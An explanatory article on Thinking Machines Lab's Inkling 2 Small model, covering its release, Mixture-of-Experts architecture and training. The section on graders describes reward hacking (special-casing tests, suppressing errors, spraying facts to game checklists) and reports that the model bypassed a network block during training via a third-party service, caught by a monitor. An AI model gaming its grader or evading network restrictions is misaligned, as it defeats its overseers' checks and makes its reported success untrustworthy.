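# Inkling 2 Small, the open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab

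## Thinking Machines Lab, its Inkling models and the November 2026 release

Inkling 2 Small is a large language model from Thinking Machines Lab, an artificial intelligence company founded in February 2025 by Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer of OpenAI. The company launched the model on 5 November 2026. It takes text and images as input and produces text, including code. It has 594 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each unit of text. For the first few days, it ran only on the company's service. About 11 November, after outside safety testing, Murati announced the release of the model's weights, which let others run and modify it on their own machines.

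Most of the strongest models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, wrote in its launch-day article *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that Inkling 2 Small would become the highest-scoring downloadable model from outside China if its weights were published.

### Basic terms

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers and a comparatively short program that uses them. Training sets these numbers, which are called parameters or weights. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. The program uses the weights and the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

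Inkling 2 Small has two parameter counts because it is a Mixture-of-Experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The total, 594 billion, determines how much memory the model needs. At one byte per parameter, it needs roughly 594 gigabytes, far more than a laptop can hold. The active count, 17 billion, determines how much arithmetic each token requires. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) uses a rule of thumb of two operations per active parameter per token, which comes to about 34 billion operations per token for Inkling 2 Small. Multiplying that by the number of tokens in an answer gives a rough measure of the computing used to produce it.

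Training happens in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of material. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the first Inkling was pre-trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data or for a new purpose.

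In a demonstration from the same launch, the company asked Inkling to fine-tune itself to avoid the letter "e", which instructions alone do not reliably achieve. The model drafted a plan, generated practice examples and a test, ran the training job, and then loaded the new weights. After that, its answers contained no e's, and nobody had to ask for this in each prompt. A company could also use fine-tuning to make a model answer in its house style or know its product codes.

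Inkling did that work inside OpenCode, an agent harness, which is software that lets a model read files, run commands, see the results and continue through many steps. Developers and outside testers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A model's success at a long task depends partly on its harness, so two testers can run the same model on the same benchmark and get different scores if they use different harnesses.

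### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Anyone with the file can run the model without the developer's knowledge, fine-tune it, and share the altered version, and the developer cannot recall it. Third parties routinely do this. For example, Unsloth's *Inkling-2-Mini-GGUF* is a copy of a smaller Inkling model, converted to a format for running on personal computers.

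Open source requires more than open weights. Open-source software comes with its source code and the right to change it. The nearest equivalent for a language model would include the training code and a usable description of the training data. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit behind the best-known definition of open source, asks for both. The first Inkling fell far short on data. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the model and its licence on his blog the day after its launch, but found that the company's documentation of its training data disclosed almost nothing. People who download Inkling can therefore examine and modify it, but they can't rebuild it and have little way to check what it was trained on.

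Thinking Machines Lab released the first generation of Inkling under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits commercial use, modification and redistribution as long as the notices stay attached. The licence has no list of forbidden uses. However, in *Apache-2.0 license clarification*, a discussion on Inkling's page at Hugging Face (the main public site for sharing models), a user argues that the company's Model Acceptable Use Policy covers the weights themselves as well as access through the company's service. If the user is right, anyone who downloads Inkling is subject to restrictions they would not expect from the licence's name. The complaint concerns the first Inkling, but it would apply equally to any later model released with the same policy.

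### The company

Thinking Machines Lab raised a large seed round in 2025, before it had a product to sell. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* puts the round at a record $2 billion and the company's valuation at $12 billion. The chipmaker Nvidia was among the investors. The company has since reportedly signed a multibillion-dollar computing deal with Google Cloud. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* cites one person with knowledge of the talks and describes negotiations to raise at least $1 billion more at a valuation of $40 billion or above.

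The first product was Tinker, a paid service for fine-tuning models on the company's machines. It appeared at the start of October 2025; the blogger guynich (2025) mentions the announcement as that week's news in a post dated 3 October. The company then had no language model of its own to offer, and the models that are now Tinker's showpiece came later.

Dina (2026), in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*, reported in June 2026 on Murati's first appearance in 18 months. Murati argued that AI has too few structural checks and previewed what the company calls interaction models, a system for live collaboration with a person. The company released the first Inkling about six weeks later.

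Thinking Machines Lab gives its mission as building "AI that extends human will and judgment". Commercially, it has pursued this through customization. Axios describes the company as betting that businesses care less about having the smartest general model than about having one they can train on their private data and run on machines they control. In its launch post, the company acknowledged that its first model, Inkling, was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". It instead emphasized that Inkling handled several kinds of input, reasoned efficiently, and could be fine-tuned by customers on Tinker. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) likewise presents the model as a system for firms to adapt, from a lab that admitted the model was not the best.

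Few organizations own the hardware to fine-tune a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and Thinking Machines Lab rents it to them through Tinker. Giving away a popular model is therefore likely to bring in paying customers, though anyone with enough hardware can use the weights without paying the company.

According to Axios, Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. In its report on Inkling, Axios cautioned that releasing one open model did not commit Thinking Machines Lab to opening the rest, and guessed that Murati might decide case by case according to risk. Less than four months after that report, the company launched Inkling 2 Small with its weights closed.

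### The Inkling family

The company released four Inkling models between July and November 2026.

| Model | Launch | Total parameters | Active parameters | Input | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July 2026 | 975 billion | 41 billion | Text, images, audio | At launch |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July 2026 | 276 billion | 12 billion | Text, images, audio | At launch |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November 2026 | 594 billion | 17 billion | Text, images | About 11 November |
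| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November 2026 | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion | Text, images | At launch |

The name "Small" is misleading, since Inkling 2 Small has more than twice the total parameters of Inkling-Small and about three-fifths as many as the original full-size Inkling. The name refers to the model's position in the second generation. Park (2026), in *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small*, a post on the Korean forum for users of the PyTorch programming library, reports that the company describes the model as one of a series of sizes and promised more soon. The name fits somewhat better by active parameters, since each token takes about 40 percent more arithmetic than in Inkling-Small and well under half as much as in Inkling.

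The choice of parameter count matters because the two counts seem to affect different abilities. The first generation offers a rough comparison. Inkling-Small began training after Inkling, with a revised recipe. Its training included distillation, in which it learned from the larger model, followed by two more weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. It scored slightly higher than Inkling on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, by 31.6 percent to 29.7, and also did better on agentic coding. Inkling still had broader knowledge and better factual accuracy. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab concludes that a model's store of facts depends mostly on its total parameter count. If so, the doubling from the old Small to the new one should increase what the model knows, while better training could improve its reasoning at any size.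 The first-generation comparison can't separate the effects of recipe and size, because both changed together.

Thinking Machines Lab trained its first-generation models from scratch. However, Axios reports that Inkling, an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, was trained in its last phase on data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

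Inkling 2 Small does not accept audio, whereas the first-generation Inkling and Inkling-Small accept recorded speech and other audio directly. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* came with a demonstration in which people could talk to the model in real time. The company lists the lack of audio input among Inkling 2 Small's limitations, and Park notes that it gave no reason for the change. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) confirms that Inkling 2 Mini also accepts only text and images. A developer who built a voice application on the first generation has to stay with it or add a separate speech-recognition system.

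Inkling 2 Mini differs from the other Inkling models in its memory needs and architecture. It needs about 20 gigabytes of memory, and the company's researchers ran it offline on a laptop during a flight. It also sends every token through its middle layers three times. This repetition raises the weights used per token from 3.4 billion to the equivalent of 5.4 billion, so some tables list the higher number.

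### From hosted model to published weights

Thinking Machines Lab put early versions of Inkling 2 Small on OpenCode under the name "Fledge-Alpha" to see how well the model performed on real programming work. Some people therefore used it before they knew its actual name.

Thinking Machines Lab officially launched the model on Thursday 5 November. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced that it would at first be available only through Tinker, "with closed weights". The company planned to publish the full weights under Apache 2.0 the following week, once external safety testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) were complete. Artificial Analysis therefore classed the model as proprietary that day. Customers could fine-tune it and talk to it in Tinker's Playground, a chat page for developers. But the company would not let them download fine-tuned versions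 until it released the weights, because anyone who had such a version would in effect have the model.

Two days later, on 7 November, Park found that the company had not yet posted the weights on Hugging Face. Murati's announcement came about Wednesday, 11 November, within the week the company had named. The closed period therefore lasted about six days.

This was a new way for Thinking Machines Lab to launch a model. It had published the weights of both Inkling and Inkling-Small on the day each was released. Inkling-Small was a partial precedent, however, because the company previewed it on 15 July, alongside Inkling, and published the weights 15 days later. Axios reported at the time of the preview that the weights would follow after testing. The company kept training the model after the preview, so the released version was different.

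The company presented the November sequence as following a policy it had already set out in the essay *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. In Park's summary, the essay treats a fine-tuning service as a middle step between letting people query a model and giving them the weights. Customers can train the model on their own data, while the company can still monitor how they use it and withdraw access. The company did not require this step for every second-generation model. When Inkling 2 Mini appeared on 20 November, its weights were on Hugging Face the same day.

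## What the specifications and released files show about the design

A company that publishes a model's weights normally also publishes a configuration file, which lists the network's dimensions, and the code that builds the network from that file. Anyone can check a claim that a model has 66 layers by opening the configuration file. Benchmark scores are much harder to check, because reproducing one takes the right harness, the right settings and a lot of computing.

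The only confirmed specifications of Inkling 2 Small are the two parameter counts from Thinking Machines Lab and the image input. The number of layers, the number of experts, the attention pattern, the position encoding and the image encoder are unconfirmed, but all of them can be read from the configuration file. The first Inkling's values may not apply, because the company changed the design between generations. But the first Inkling is the best-documented model in the family, and its documentation explains what each part does.

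### How a Mixture-of-Experts layer works

A language model of this type is a stack of layers. Between layers, each token is a vector, a list of numbers (6,144 of them in the first Inkling). Within each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and then a feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms each vector separately. In a dense model, each layer has one large feed-forward network that every token passes through. A Mixture-of-Experts layer instead has many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

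The router is a table with one row of numbers per expert. To score an expert, it multiplies the token's vector by that expert's row, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the rest. It then converts the k scores into weights that add up to one, runs the chosen experts, multiplies each output by its weight and sums the results. Many designs also include shared experts, which run on every token whatever the scores. For a token vector x, a common version is:

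sᵢ = rᵢ · x

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where j runs over the k chosen experts

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x) + Σₘ Sₘ(x), where i runs over the same k experts and m over the shared ones

Here rᵢ is the router's row for expert i, sᵢ is the score, gᵢ is the weight, Eᵢ(x) is the output of a routed expert and Sₘ(x) is the output of a shared one.

Suppose a layer has four routed experts, A to D, and one shared expert, and uses the best two routed experts for each token. The router scores A at 1, B at 3, C at −1 and D at 2. The layer runs only B and D, so A and C require no arithmetic. The weights for B and D are 0.73 and 0.27, because exp(3) is about 2.7 times exp(2). If B's output is (2, 0) and D's is (0, 4), the weighted sum is (1.46, 1.08). Adding the shared expert's output, say (0.5, −1), gives (1.96, 0.08). The layer adds this total to its input vector and passes the result on.

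The first Inkling differs from this version in one way. According to Hugging Face, its router scores the shared experts as well as the routed ones, even though the shared experts always run. Their scores can therefore affect only the weight given to their outputs, which suggests that the layer can give them more weight when no routed expert fits a token well.

The division of work among the experts emerges in training, and nobody assigns them subjects such as law or chemistry. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang et al., 2024) reports that routing in an earlier open-weight model showed no obvious pattern by topic and more of a pattern by syntax.

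### Load balancing

Without correction, a router tends to rely on a few experts. Early in training, some experts happen to be slightly more useful than others, so the router sends them more tokens. They then receive more training and become more useful still, which leads the router to send them even more tokens. The other experts hardly learn but still take up memory, so the model has far fewer working parameters than its total suggests.

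Uneven routing also slows computation, because operators of large models spread the experts over many chips. In a layer with 256 experts and 6 picks per token, as in the first Inkling, a batch of 4,096 tokens produces 24,576 assignments, an average of 96 per expert. If one expert receives 960, ten times the average, the other chips have to wait for the chip that holds it before the next layer can start.

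The older remedy is a penalty during training. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, in *Switch Transformers* (2021), multiplied the fraction of tokens each expert received by the average probability the router gave it, summed this over the experts, and multiplied by the number of experts. With four experts, the result is 1 if routing is perfectly even and 4 if every token goes to one expert with full confidence. Training adds a small multiple of this number to the model's error, which discourages uneven routing. But the penalty also pushes tokens away from experts that suit them.

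*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang et al., 2024) describes a method that avoids most of that conflict. It lowers the score of an overloaded expert and raises that of an idle one, but uses the adjusted scores only to choose experts. In the toy layer above, suppose D has been overloaded and A idle. Subtracting 0.8 lowers D's score from 2 to 1.2, and adding 0.4 raises A's from 1 to 1.4, so A gets the token. The layer still computes A's weight from its original score of 1. Which method Inkling 2 Small uses is unconfirmed.

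### What the two parameter counts imply

Inkling 2 Small activates 17 billion of its 594 billion parameters for each token, or 2.9 percent. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka puts the first Inkling at about 4.2 percent and compares it with two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Inkling 2 Small activates a smaller share of its parameters than any of these three models. The last column of the table below assumes two operations per active parameter.

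| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | 2.9% | 34 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | 64 billion |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | 4.2% | 82 billion |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 12 billion | 4.3% | 24 billion |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% | 80 billion |

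A dense model with 594 billion parameters would need about 1.2 trillion operations per token, 35 times as many as Inkling 2 Small. These figures count only multiplication by the weights. Comparing each token with all the tokens before it takes additional operations, which become substantial in very long documents.

Sparsity doesn't save memory in the same way. The next token may go to any expert, so the operator has to keep all of them loaded. The first Inkling's active parameters would fit in 82 gigabytes at two bytes each, but Unsloth lists 1,900 gigabytes for running the model at that precision.

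The first Inkling's configuration suggests that most of its parameters are in its routed experts. According to FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers, the model uses vectors of 6,144 numbers and experts with an inner width of 3,072. If each expert consists of three matrices of that size, as is usual, it holds about 57 million parameters. The 256 routed experts in each of the 64 layers would then hold 928 billion parameters, or 95 percent of the total. For each token, the model uses six routed and two shared experts per layer, which would account for about 29 billion of the 41 billion active parameters, and most of the rest are in attention.

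The remaining two layers, at the bottom of the stack, are dense and have an inner width of 24,576, eight times that of one expert. Each token goes through eight experts in the other layers, so the amount of feed-forward computation per token is the same in every layer.

Inkling 2 Small activates 2.9 percent of its parameters for each token, based on its total and active parameter counts. That share includes parts that always run, such as attention, so if the routed experts are all the same size, the router must pick less than 2.9 percent of them for each token.

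This rules out a simple copy of the smaller second-generation model. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), a software directory entry that summarizes the company's model card, reports that Inkling 2 Mini sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, or 6.25 percent. At that rate, Inkling 2 Small would have at least 37 billion active parameters. The first Inkling's rate of 6 of 256, or 2.3 percent, is arithmetically possible but would leave only about 3 billion parameters for attention, shared experts and everything else that always runs, compared with about 19 billion in the first Inkling. Inkling 2 Small therefore probably uses a smaller share of its experts than either model. The number of experts doesn't follow from this, since 4 of 256 and 8 of 512 are the same share.

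### The first Inkling in detail

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-NVFP4*, the model card for a compressed version of the first Inkling, describes a 66-layer network with both local and global attention. In an attention layer, each token produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, turns the match scores into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values. A global layer compares the token with all earlier tokens, while a local layer in Inkling uses only the most recent 512.

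Inkling has 66 layers, 55 local and 11 global, or five local layers for every global one. If all 66 were global, a token with 100,000 others before it would require 6.6 million comparisons, counting one attention head (one of the parallel copies of the comparison) per layer. Inkling's arrangement requires about 1.1 million, roughly a sixth as many. Information from far back can still reach the token through the 11 global layers, and Hugging Face notes that the last layer is global.

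The model has to keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory while it generates text. To save memory, Inkling's 64 query heads share 16 key-value heads in the local layers and 8 in the global layers. The global layers have fewer because they have to store keys and values for the whole text.

Attention by itself doesn't account for the distance between tokens. Most current models add this information with RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Inkling instead adds a learned number to each match score. It computes this number from the tokens' content and the distance between them, using a fourth vector that each token has alongside its query, key and value.

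Raschka found a limit to this in the configuration and code. The position term covers the full 512 tokens of a local layer but only 1,024 tokens in a global one. A global layer can still use a token 50,000 places back, but the term doesn't distinguish it from one 5,000 places back, so any information about their order has to come from something else. This may affect how the model handles very long documents.

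Every layer of the first Inkling also contains four short convolutions. A short convolution mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it:

cₜ = w₀xₜ + w₁xₜ₋₁ + w₂xₜ₋₂ + w₃xₜ₋₃

Here xₜ is the vector at position t, and training sets the weights w. Two of the four convolutions act on the keys and the values. The other two act on the outputs of the attention half and the expert half, just before the layer adds those outputs to the running vector. If each of the 6,144 entries has its own four weights, as is usual, one convolution needs about 25,000 parameters, less than a two-thousandth of a single expert. Hugging Face's intuition is that the convolutions handle immediate neighbours, which frees attention and the experts for other work.

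The first Inkling encodes images with a four-layer network that merges neighbouring pixels step by step until one vector represents each patch. The main model then processes these vectors together with the text. Many other models use a separate, much larger vision network instead. The model card recommends images between 40 and 4,096 pixels on each side.

The release also includes a drafter, a set of extra layers that predict several tokens ahead. The main model checks these predictions together and keeps the ones that match its own, so it produces the same text as it would alone, but faster.

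The first Inkling can consider up to 1,048,576 tokens of text at once, a limit called its context length. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* gives a limit of up to a million tokens for the smaller first-generation model. The maximum for Inkling 2 Small is unconfirmed. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab used a context of 256,000 tokens in reinforcement learning, and that Tinker offers the model at 64,000 and 256,000. These are training and product settings, and the model itself may accept more.

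### Attention residuals and canon layers

The researcher Songlin Yang gives the most specific account of the second generation's architecture. Yang reports that Inkling 2 combines attention residuals with "canon" short convolutions placed after the attention and MLP outputs. The two ideas come from separate papers. Canon layers pass information between neighbouring tokens, and attention residuals change how information moves from layer to layer.

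Zeyuan Allen-Zhu introduced canon layers in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (2025), naming them after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody a few beats apart. A canon layer is a short convolution of the kind in the formula above, and it is meant to address a weakness of attention. Suppose a text contains "Ada Oslo" and much later "Ada" again. To continue with "Oslo", the model has to find the token that followed the earlier "Ada", but the key at "Oslo" contains nothing about the word before it. An ordinary model therefore needs one attention layer to copy "Ada" into the vector at "Oslo" and a later layer to find the match. A convolution does the copying with very little computation, so a single attention layer can find the match.

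Allen-Zhu tested this on artificial tasks, each designed to isolate one ability, such as following a chain of links through a shuffled list. Adding canon layers roughly doubled the number of reasoning steps a model could complete. It also made models with no position encoding perform as well as models with RoPE. The second result may help explain how the first Inkling works with a position term that stops at 1,024 tokens, since the convolutions also carry information about order.

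Allen-Zhu's paper places the convolutions before and inside the attention and MLP halves, while Yang's description places them after both. The first Inkling already had two of its four convolutions there, so this part of the second-generation design looks like a continuation. It is unconfirmed whether the convolutions on the keys and values also remain. Attention residuals appear to be new, because Raschka describes the first Inkling's outputs as joining an ordinary residual stream.

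Each half-layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. The input to any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus all earlier outputs, each with a weight of exactly one. Late in a 66-layer model, that sum has more than 130 terms. Its magnitude tends to grow with depth, so any single output becomes a smaller part of it, and a late layer has no direct way to pick out a particular early output.

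The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI proposed a remedy in *Attention Residuals* (2026). Their method applies the mechanism of attention to the layers themselves. Each layer has a learned query vector, compares it with the outputs of the earlier layers, and takes a weighted average:

hₗ = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(qₗ · norm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(qₗ · norm(vⱼ))

Here hₗ is the input to layer l, vᵢ is an earlier output (v₀ is the starting vector), qₗ is the layer's query, and "norm" scales every output to a standard size so that large outputs don't get more weight just because of their size. Suppose a layer has three earlier vectors with match scores of 0, 2 and 1. An ordinary residual stream would add them with a weight of 1 each, while the attention residual gives them weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The weights depend on the token, so the same layer can draw on different depths for different words.

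Keeping every earlier output available takes memory and, in a model spread over many chips, increases traffic between them. The Kimi Team therefore also tested a version that groups layers into blocks. It adds outputs in the ordinary way within a block and applies the weighted average only across blocks. In their experiments, this version reached the same prediction error as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computing. It also improved benchmark results in a model with 48 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

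Yang's report can be checked directly against the weights file and the code. Attention residuals need a learned query for each layer, and those queries must appear as separate entries in the weights file. The convolutions' weights must too, and the code shows where in the layer the convolutions act. The following comparison between the generations includes Yang's account.

| Feature | Inkling | Inkling 2 Small |
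|---|---|---|
| Layers | 66 | Unconfirmed |
| Routed experts | 256, of which 6 per token | Count unconfirmed; under 2.9% per token if all are equal in size |
| Shared experts | 2 | Unconfirmed |
| Attention | 5 local layers to 1 global | Unconfirmed |
| Position encoding | Learned relative term | Unconfirmed |
| Short convolutions | Four per layer | After attention and MLP outputs (Yang) |
| Residual connections | Ordinary sum | Attention residuals (Yang) |
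| Image encoder | Four-layer patch network | Unconfirmed |
| Context | 1,048,576 tokens | Maximum unconfirmed; 256,000 in use |

### Which choices produced the gains

The files can show that a component is present, but measuring what it contributes requires an ablation, in which researchers train the same model with and without the component and compare the results. Raschka noted that the first Inkling's release included no ablation that isolated the short convolutions, and asked for one, along with ablations of the position term and of a normalization step that rescales each token's vector before the first layer. Without such results, nobody outside the company can tell whether these parts improve the model's answers, make training more stable or do very little.

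It is harder to tell how much the architecture contributed in the second generation, because Inkling 2 Small differs from Inkling-Small in total size, sparsity, training and, apparently, residual connections. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the gains to improvements at every step of training, including more efficient pre-training and a large reinforcement learning run. If that is right, the architecture may account for only a small part of the improvement. But it could also have helped make pre-training more efficient, which is the kind of benefit the Kimi Team measured.

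The controlled comparisons in the two papers make it plausible that both components help. But Allen-Zhu worked with artificial tasks and academic-scale models, and the Kimi Team's largest model had less than a tenth of Inkling 2 Small's parameters. Neither tested the combination that Yang describes. The combined benefit may be smaller than the sum of the separate benefits, since both changes make it easier for information to reach the layers that need it.

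Outsiders with the weights can switch off a component in the finished model and measure how much worse it gets, which takes less compute than training a new model without it. This shows how much the trained model depends on the component, but not how well the model would have done without it, because every other weight was adjusted in training with the component in place. A model that fails completely when its convolutions are switched off might have learned to do the same work through attention if it had never had them.

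Speed is easier for outsiders to measure, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run a fair comparison. It depends on the number of operations, memory traffic and how evenly work is spread across the experts. Raschka says a fair comparison between models requires the same numerical precision, batch size, division of experts across chips, attention software and hardware.

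## What the developer says about training, and how the effort setting works

Almost everything known about how Inkling 2 Small was trained comes from Thinking Machines Lab, because outsiders can inspect the finished weights but can't rerun the training. Much of the company's account comes by way of *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a report on the launch by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The account is fairly detailed about the scale of the training and how the model's attempts were scored, but has few details about the data.

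### Pre-training

智东西 reports that the company first trained the model on 8.4 trillion tokens in 68 hours, on racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The company then trained it on another 3.8 trillion tokens of better and more recent material. The total of 12.2 trillion is a little over a quarter of the first Inkling's 45 trillion.

The computation needed for pre-training grows with the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. By that measure, Inkling 2 Small needed about a ninth as much as the first Inkling. The company credits "more efficient pre-training" for part of the model's improvement. Pre-training did use less computation, but the published scores were measured after reinforcement learning, so they don't show how good the model was when pre-training ended.

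Some of the speed presumably came from the number format. The company trained the model in NVFP4, an Nvidia format that stores each number in four bits, plus scaling factors that small groups of numbers share. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers but round more. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* gives the example of a format that can hold 3 and 4 but nothing between them, so 3.2 becomes 3. One such error is harmless, but errors build up across layers and training steps and can impair learning.

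Developers more often train at higher precision and compress the model afterwards, which can reduce accuracy. A model trained in four bits has already adapted to the rounding. RigBase's *Best home rig for Inkling 2 Small*, a page in a hardware database, puts the official NVFP4 file at about 393 gigabytes. That is 5.3 bits per parameter, so some parts of the model probably remain at higher precision.

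The company then added traces, which are records of a model reasoning or working through a task with tools. It sampled them from Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and from its own earlier models, and kept those that passed checks for correctness and alignment. The first generation had a similar step, with data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models, and Thinking Machines Lab said that step took a small fraction of the computing. It is unclear how much Kimi K3 contributed to Inkling 2 Small, because the reported token counts don't include the traces.

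### The reinforcement learning run

For the first Inkling, the company trained reasoning and agentic skills separately, then merged them by distillation, in which one student model learned from several specialist teachers. A student can only approximate its teachers, and in separate runs no model trains on tasks that need both kinds of skill. For Inkling 2 Small, the company trained all the skills together in one run on 2,048 chips. The run lasted nine days and 1,075 steps, and produced more than 17 million rollouts, or complete attempts at a task.

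These figures work out at about 12 minutes and 16,000 rollouts per step. The median rollout took eight minutes, but one in a hundred took four hours or more. If every step had waited for its slowest rollouts, the run would have lasted at least 179 days. The company must have kept updating the weights while long rollouts were still running, as it did with the first Inkling. The drawback is that the weights may have changed about 20 times before a four-hour rollout is scored, so the score partly reflects an older version of the model.

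The first Inkling went through more rollouts than Inkling 2 Small, over 30 million. Thinking Machines Lab reported that each doubling of the training added about the same number of points to the model's score on a set of reasoning tests, and that this held throughout. Rollout counts are a poor way to compare the two generations, because one rollout can be a short answer to a mathematics question or hours of programming.

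The tasks in the second-generation run covered coding, documents, vision, tool use and scientific questions. Hundreds of thousands of them were long coding tasks, which Thinking Machines Lab says it ran in several agent harnesses. A model trained in only one harness may depend on that harness's tool names and formats. For this reason, the company had already randomized the tools and their descriptions in the first generation.

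The company also varied the method of context compaction. The context limit in this run was 256,000 tokens, and the files, commands and error messages from a long programming job can exceed that. Before the context reaches the limit, the harness replaces older material with something shorter, often a summary that the model writes, and the model continues from that and the most recent steps.

Compaction can lose information the model needs later. If the summary records that the model fixed a bug but leaves out that its first attempt broke the login page, the model may try that approach again. Some harnesses compact by summarizing, and others by deleting old tool output. Training with several methods gives the model practice at writing useful summaries and at recovering information that a harness has dropped.

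### Graders and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. For code, the score usually comes from unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and check its output. Unit tests take little compute and are consistent, but they check only a sample of what the code should do. For example, if a date parser wrongly rejects 29 February, a test might check that it now accepts 29 February 2024. The model could correct the leap-year rule, or it could add a line that accepts only that date. Training reinforces both fixes because both pass the test. The second is called reward hacking, which means that the model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

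The company used hidden tests for coding tasks. The model can't read these tests and copy the answers, but it can still guess what they are likely to check. It can also write code that suppresses errors instead of fixing them, or pass every test while making a mess of files that no test covers.

Thinking Machines Lab therefore added what it calls an agentic grader to many of the coding tasks, a model that evaluates how Inkling 2 Small approached the problem as well as whether the code passed. Such a grader can mark down the parser that accepts a single date, an edit to a test file, or a large rewrite that nobody asked for. It can also reward good habits that test results don't show, such as checking the work before declaring it finished. The company says that Inkling 2 Small checks its work unprompted and follows instructions better than Inkling. Such a grader should encourage both behaviors,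 but the company has not isolated its effect.

Outside coding, developers often have no test to run on a model's work. In *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), its account of training a model for office work, Paper Instruments gives the examples of diligence memos and litigation chronologies. Their quality depends on judgment, and Paper Instruments concludes that the reward has to be designed for each task. For Inkling 2 Small, Thinking Machines Lab scored documents and tool use with rubrics and model judges, and web applications by comparing screenshots.

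In training the first generation, Thinking Machines Lab scored answers against a checklist of points that a good answer should contain. It found that models could game the checklist by "spraying plausibly relevant facts" so that some would match. An answer with 20 loosely related facts might match all five points on a checklist, even if six of the facts were false. The company therefore added a second grader that looked up each factual claim on the web and penalized claims that failed the check.

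That repair fixed one weakness the developers had noticed. A grader that judges working style has other weaknesses. It can't penalize faults it doesn't detect, and it may score a confident explanation above a correct one. Over millions of attempts, the model picks up the grader's biases.

During training, a monitor that reviewed the model's actions afterwards found that the model had bypassed a network block through a third-party service that its search tool could reach. According to 智东西, the company paused training, hardened its systems and removed the tasks that needed a network connection. It added a second monitor that checks each tool call before it runs, then resumed training. Unit tests would not have revealed the bypass because they examine only the finished code. The company deserves some credit for disclosing the incident, though outsiders cannot tell how many similar cases the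 monitors missed.

The company also filtered out traces that contained misconduct, penalized violations during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for abandoning tasks that it could not complete. Without that last reward, a model facing an impossible task can score only by cheating. For example, if a success scores 1 and a faked success escapes notice one time in five, faking scores 0.2 on average and an honest failure scores nothing. A reward of 0.3 for reporting that the task is impossible would make honesty the better choice. But it would also make giving up the better choice on any difficult task where the chance of success is below 30 percent, unless the grader can tell difficult tasks from impossible ones.

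The company also used self-distillation. It gave a teacher model written rules of conduct in its prompt. The new model produced its own answers without seeing the rules, and training moved its word choices towards those the teacher would have made at each point. If this works, the new model behaves as though the rules were in its prompt.

On the company's internal measure of misconduct, where lower is better, Inkling 2 Small scored 14.9, compared with 75.2 for Inkling-Small and 0.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The improvement over Inkling-Small is large, but it reflects all these changes together, and the company designed both the training and the measure.

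### What remains undisclosed about the data

The company has given token counts for Inkling 2 Small's pre-training and named one outside model that supplied traces. It has not said which websites, books and code make up the 12.2 trillion tokens, or in what proportions. Nobody outside the company can check whether the data included questions from public benchmarks, or whose copyrighted work it included.

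Documentation was already sparse for the first generation of Inkling. Simon Willison found the data documentation nearly empty and the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. The data documentation, a Thinking Machines Lab page titled *Training Data Documentation*, describes the company's general practices rather than any particular model. The company lists its sources as public data, data from partners and synthetic data, and acknowledges that the material may include personal information and protected works.

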